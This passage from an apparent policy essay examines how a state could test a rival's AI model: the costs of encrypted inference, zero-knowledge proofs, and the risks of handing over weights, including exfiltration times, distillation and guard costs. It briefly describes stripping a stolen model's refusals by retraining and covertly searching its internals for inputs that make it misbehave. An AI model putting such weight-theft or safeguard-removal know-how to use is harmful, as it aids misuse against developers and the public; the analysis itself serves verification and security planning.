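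The fastest systems also assume that both sides follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the data they receive. With homomorphic encryption, a rival could break the rules by running a weaker model on the encrypted probe and returning a valid encrypted answer. More robust forms of multi-party computation don't need this assumption, but the most efficient forms generally do. These efficient forms also require both sides to know the model's architecture, which a developer may want to hide.

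### What encrypted inference costs

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches on the same hardware by running Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on an H100 GPU without protection, in an enclave, and by multi-party computation between two machines. One 100-token sample took 0.0530 seconds without protection and 0.0535 seconds in the enclave, an overhead of about 1%. This supports NVIDIA's low estimate for a model that fits on one GPU, although the enclave slowed a much smaller model, BERT-Base, by 18%.

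Multi-party computation took 12.27 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long as running the model without protection. The two machines would have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes for 5,153 samples, or 39 gigabytes per sample. Sending 39 gigabytes over their 24-gigabit connection takes about 13 seconds, so the network was probably the main limit. At these rates, a test of 1,495 short probes would take about five hours and generate 58 terabytes of traffic, which two states could manage.

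Newer systems are faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports taking about 26% less time than Sigma, the system behind the figures in *TRUCE*, on the small language model BERT-large. But a verifier would need a much larger improvement to test a leading model.

Homomorphic encryption has improved more quickly. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues took 366 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and number of tokens on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. It combined a different method of encrypted inference with a program that automatically plans how to divide the work between GPUs.

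| Protection | Model | Hardware | Time to process one short text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 2, 7 billion | one H100 | 0.053 s | Rajore and colleagues |
| Enclave | Llama 2, 7 billion | one H100 | 0.054 s | Rajore and colleagues |
| Multi-party computation | Llama 2, 7 billion | two H100s | 12.3 s | Rajore and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3, 8 billion | one H100 | 366 s | Fan and colleagues |
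| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3, 8 billion | one H100 | 94.5 s | You and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3, 8 billion | eight H100s | 25.3 s | You and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3, 8 billion | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s | You and colleagues |

The times in the table cover reading a text of only about 100 words, not writing a long answer, but that is enough for a multiple-choice question. At 25.3 seconds each, 1,495 such questions would take about 10.5 hours on eight H100s and cost about $340 at $4 per GPU-hour.

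Longer answers take far more time and money, because the model produces them one token at a time. If each further token also took 25.3 seconds, a 500-token answer would take three and a half hours. All 1,495 answers would take 219 days on one eight-GPU server, or about a week on 30 of them. That would cost around $170,000, so a state could afford it for a small model.

The models that matter most under an agreement are much larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 200 times as many parameters as the version of Llama 3 in the table, and which few experts it uses for each token depends on the text. To hide the probe, the host would have to run all the experts or find another way to conceal which ones were used. If the power-grid folder contained 100,000 tokens, and the time grew only in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the text, reading the folder once would take about 46 days on eight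 H100s. The real time would probably be longer, because some of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

### Proving which model produced the answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose the owner has published a fingerprint $h$ of its weights $W$. The verifier sends a probe $x$, and the owner returns an answer $y$ with a proof that it knows some $W$ for which

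$$H(W) = h \quad \text{and} \quad M(W, x) = y,$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $M$ is the model's calculation. The verifier learns that the fingerprinted model really gave this answer, but learns nothing else about the weights. The owner can no longer switch to a weaker model when the probe arrives.

Such a proof does not hide the probe by itself. The owner has to run the model on $x$ to produce the answer and the proof, so it can read the probe just as it would in an ordinary test. According to Gloria Z, generating the proof also slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

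In principle, the owner could run its model on a homomorphically encrypted probe and then prove that it had used the fingerprinted weights. The owner could not read the probe or substitute another model, and neither side would need to trust a chip maker. But the owner would have to prove every step of a calculation that encryption already makes far slower. Llama 3 needs 94.5 seconds to read 100 encrypted words on one GPU. If the proof multiplied the work by 1,000, that would take more than 26 hours.

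## What the tested party risks if its weights are stolen

Encrypted inference is still too slow for the largest models, and a rival that hosts an enclave may be able to break into it. A verifier that wants to keep its probes secret may therefore ask for a copy of the weights. Before agreeing, the tested party has to consider what it would lose if the verifier kept the copy for its own use.

### What a thief gets

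*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense, needing only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

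Both models date from 2023. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so outsiders can only guess at the cost of the leading models of 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of rules for protecting AI models from states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion, which suggests how much they think a state might pay for a leading model. Their main concern is a developer whose models can do most of its AI research. Such a model would be worth more for that research than for what customers pay to use it, and a rival with a copy could use it for its own research.

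The thief also escapes the owner's safeguards. Classifiers and account checks run on the owner's servers, so they don't come with the weights, and further training can remove the model's own refusals. A verifier running an honest test would also want to remove these safeguards, so an owner who sees it happening cannot tell testing from misuse.

Stolen weights give a rival clues to how the owner builds its models. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival whose designs were 16 months behind, and who could catch up by studying the weights, could then reach the same performance with a quarter of the computing. This saving is an upper limit, because some of the progress comes from training methods and data, which the weights reveal only in part.

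Finally, a thief can search its copy for weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that access to a model's internal values lets evaluators automate the search for inputs that make it misbehave. A thief can run the same search without the owner seeing the failed attempts, then use the successful inputs against the owner's deployed model. If the owner's armed forces rely on that model, this could do more harm than losing the money spent on training.

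Stolen weights are less useful to a state that is short of chips. One server can run a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a large research program would need thousands of GPUs.

### Permanent loss, falling value

A verifier can replace leaked probes by writing new ones, but the owner of stolen weights has no similar remedy. Even if the owner releases a better model, the thief can still use the old one and make as many copies as it likes.

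But the value of the copy falls. If the computing needed to match a model halves every eight months, a model that cost $C$ to train would cost

$$V(t) = C \cdot 2^{-t/8}$$

to reproduce $t$ months later. A $1 billion model would cost $500 million to match after eight months and $125 million after two years. This is a rough guide, since it treats the whole training cost as computing and ignores changes in the price of chips.

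CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5 gives a similar period. By that measure, someone who stole GPT-5's weights on its release day would have been about eight months ahead of people who waited to download V4 for free.

A model's power to do harm does not fall in the same way. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. Weaknesses found in an old model may also be present in its successors, since developers often reuse designs and training data.

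### How well developers protect their weights

RAND defined five security levels for model weights in 2024, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks the system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts | access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | most opportunistic attacks by professionals | weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
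| SL3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | fewer people with access, dedicated machines for weights |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers |

RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that some of the measures it needs might take five years to develop. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

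Later estimates place AI companies well below SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few might have begun work on SL4. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts their security at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some progress toward SL4, including limits on outgoing data, but the company enforces these limits in its network, and SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware.

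Anthropic has not claimed to be able to stop every state. A version of its safety policy quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* covers criminals, corporate spies and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their draft, but that does not mean either company has adopted it. No government appears to have said publicly which level its own AI systems or its country's developers have reached.

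A determined state might be able to steal a company's weights without being given a copy, so the owner should count only the extra risk of handing one over. If the test raises the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 4%, the extra risk is one percentage point. For a secret military model on an isolated network, the starting risk may be much lower, so almost all of the risk would come from the test.

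### Theft, break-ins and copying through outputs

The best-known losses of weights are leaks. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's Llama appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. Both leaks involved copies the developers had shared, Meta with approved researchers and Mistral with an early-access customer whose employee it blamed. These people had far less reason to misuse a copy than a rival state would.

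There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no state has done so. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In other cases, intruders gained access to something other than the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw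 remained open for several weeks but that nobody took any weights. Anthropic could therefore end the intruders' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if they had copied the model.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which requires only the model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved its strongest models, the Fable or Mythos class. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the company accuses Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of copying its models. Anthropic competes with these developers, so its accusation deserves some caution.

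Distillation gives the copier less than theft does. The copier must pay to train its own model, which may imitate the original well only on the kinds of questions the copier asked. The owner can also notice the requests and close the accounts. But a verifier with its own copy of the weights could distill the model without the owner noticing, then delete the weights, truthfully report that it had done so, and keep the imitation.

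### How long it takes to copy a model

The published files of DeepSeek V4 Pro come to 865 gigabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*. If $S$ is the size in bytes and $R$ is the speed of the connection in bits per second, the transfer takes

$$t = \frac{8S}{R}$$

seconds.

| Speed of the connection | Time to move 865 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 12 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1 hour 55 minutes |
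| 100 megabits per second | 19 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 80 days |
| 10 kilobits per second | 22 years |

Many offices have a one-gigabit connection, over which a thief could copy the whole model in an afternoon. Willison's later note *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* gives the size of the August version of V4 Pro as 893 gigabytes, which would take only about four minutes longer. To avoid notice, the thief could use 1% of the connection and finish in eight days. Compressing the weights first, from about 4 bits per parameter to 2, would roughly halve these times but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

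### Safeguards for a handed-over copy

The verifier could run the copy in a room with no network links to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues describe such a room for developers' own use, with no wireless devices and with shielding against stray radio signals. They base it on American rules for rooms where officials handle intelligence secrets, so a large state would already know how to build one. Isolation hardly weakens a test with self-contained tasks, such as finding the flaw in the power-grid software. A task that needs the live internet would have to use a simulation of it. The room makes theft by a third country harder, but it gives the owner little protection against the verifier, which controls the building.

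The owner could send its own guards. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to be present in the most sensitive areas, and a treaty could require one from each state. Keeping two of the owner's guards at the door day and night takes about ten people, since each works about 35 hours of a 168-hour week. If each guard costs an assumed $200,000 a year, the total is $2 million a year. The guards must not see the probes, so they need to stay outside the room where the testers work, as in Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an unfinished research task.

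Guards can stop a tester from leaving with a disk, but they cannot stop an army from seizing the weights. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover, all of which are easier for a state to carry out in its own territory.

Limits on outgoing data work better than the other defenses against secret copying over a wire. Thiergart and colleagues propose building the limit into hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. If a test produces 1,495 answers of 500 tokens each, at four bytes per token, the answers total about 3 megabytes. At 10 kilobits per second, sending them would take 40 minutes, while sending the weights would take 22 years. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. The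 limits would disrupt a test only slightly, because testers can analyze the model inside the room and send out only the results.

Distillation is still possible over a slow connection. In a month, 10 kilobits per second can carry about 3.2 gigabytes, or some 800 million tokens of the model's answers, a substantial training set. The two sides should therefore agree on a limit for the total data sent, such as 3 megabytes per test, as well as for the speed. Neither limit stops someone from carrying out a memory card in a pocket, so the searches are still necessary.

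Testing an older or smaller model costs almost nothing and reduces the loss if someone steals it. But it also weakens the test more than any other safeguard does, because an agreement to limit dangerous abilities mainly concerns the newest and largest models, and a harmless old model gives little assurance about its successor. The test is more informative if the model exceeds the limit. If DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, could carry out a forbidden task, V4 Pro very probably could too. Both sides could also use a small model to rehearse the test and look for faults in the procedure.

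Destroying the machines after a test removes any weights left on them, but not a copy that left the room earlier. For a model the size of V4 Pro, replacing $480,000 worth of GPUs after each of six tests a year would cost $2.9 million annually. GPU memory loses its contents without power, so destroying only the disks might be enough and would be much cheaper, but a distrustful owner may suspect hidden storage elsewhere in the machine. The test results would be kept, though the verifier would need a new copy of the weights to repeat a disputed test.

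### Comparing the two losses

An invented example shows how the costs compare. Suppose 8,970 single-use probes a year cost $1,000 each, and theft of the weights would cost their owner $1 billion. If $P$ is the yearly cost of the probes, $W$ the loss from a theft and $q$ the extra yearly chance of one, handing over a copy is cheaper for the two sides together if

$$qW < P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q < \frac{\$8.97 \text{ million}}{\$1 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.9\%.$$

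That is about one theft in 111 years. The threshold rises to about 7% for a two-year-old model worth $125 million and falls to 0.09% for a model worth $10 billion.

The safeguards would also cost $4.9 million, with $2 million for guards and $2.9 million for new GPUs. That leaves $4.1 million of the savings and lowers the threshold from 0.9% to 0.4%. If the single-use probes were professional tasks at $429 each, the highest published price among those compared, they would cost $3.8 million a year. That is less than the safeguards alone, so the copy would not save money even if the chance of theft were zero. A verifier might still want the copy to study the model's internals, but it could not justify the request by the cost of writing questions.

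Nobody can measure $q$ accurately enough to use the formula with confidence. There is no public record of rival states exchanging secret models, and the formula gives opposite answers when $q$ is 0.4% and when it is 4%.

The larger problem is that each rival considers only its own expenses and risks. The verifier pays the whole $8.97 million for single-use probes. It would save that money by testing a copy of the weights, but the owner would bear the risk of theft. On these figures alone, the owner prefers single-use probes if handing over a copy adds any risk.

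The verifier could offer to share its savings. If the extra chance of theft were 0.5%, the owner's expected loss would be $5 million a year, and a payment of $7 million would seem to leave both sides better off. This might work between two companies with an insurer, but here the verifier would also be the most likely thief, and could decide to steal after the owner had accepted the money.

Suppose the stolen weights are worth $600 million to the verifier. Subtracting that gain from the owner's loss would reduce the net harm from a theft to $400 million and raise the threshold to about 2.2%. The owner would find that calculation absurd, because its rival's gain makes it less secure. As with a host's promise to delete probes, a self-interested verifier refrains from theft only if $pL > G$, where $p$ is the chance of discovery, $L$ is the penalty and $G$ is the gain. With a gain of $600 million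 and a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $12 billion. The owner could ask for a deposit of that size, but it would have to prove the theft to claim the money.

Exchanging copies would expose both sides to theft, but the state with the better models would lose more. The exchange would be especially uneven if one side had already published its weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most known leading Chinese models as openly available. China could therefore get a secret American model in return for weights the United States can already download, unless China also handed over models it had kept hidden.
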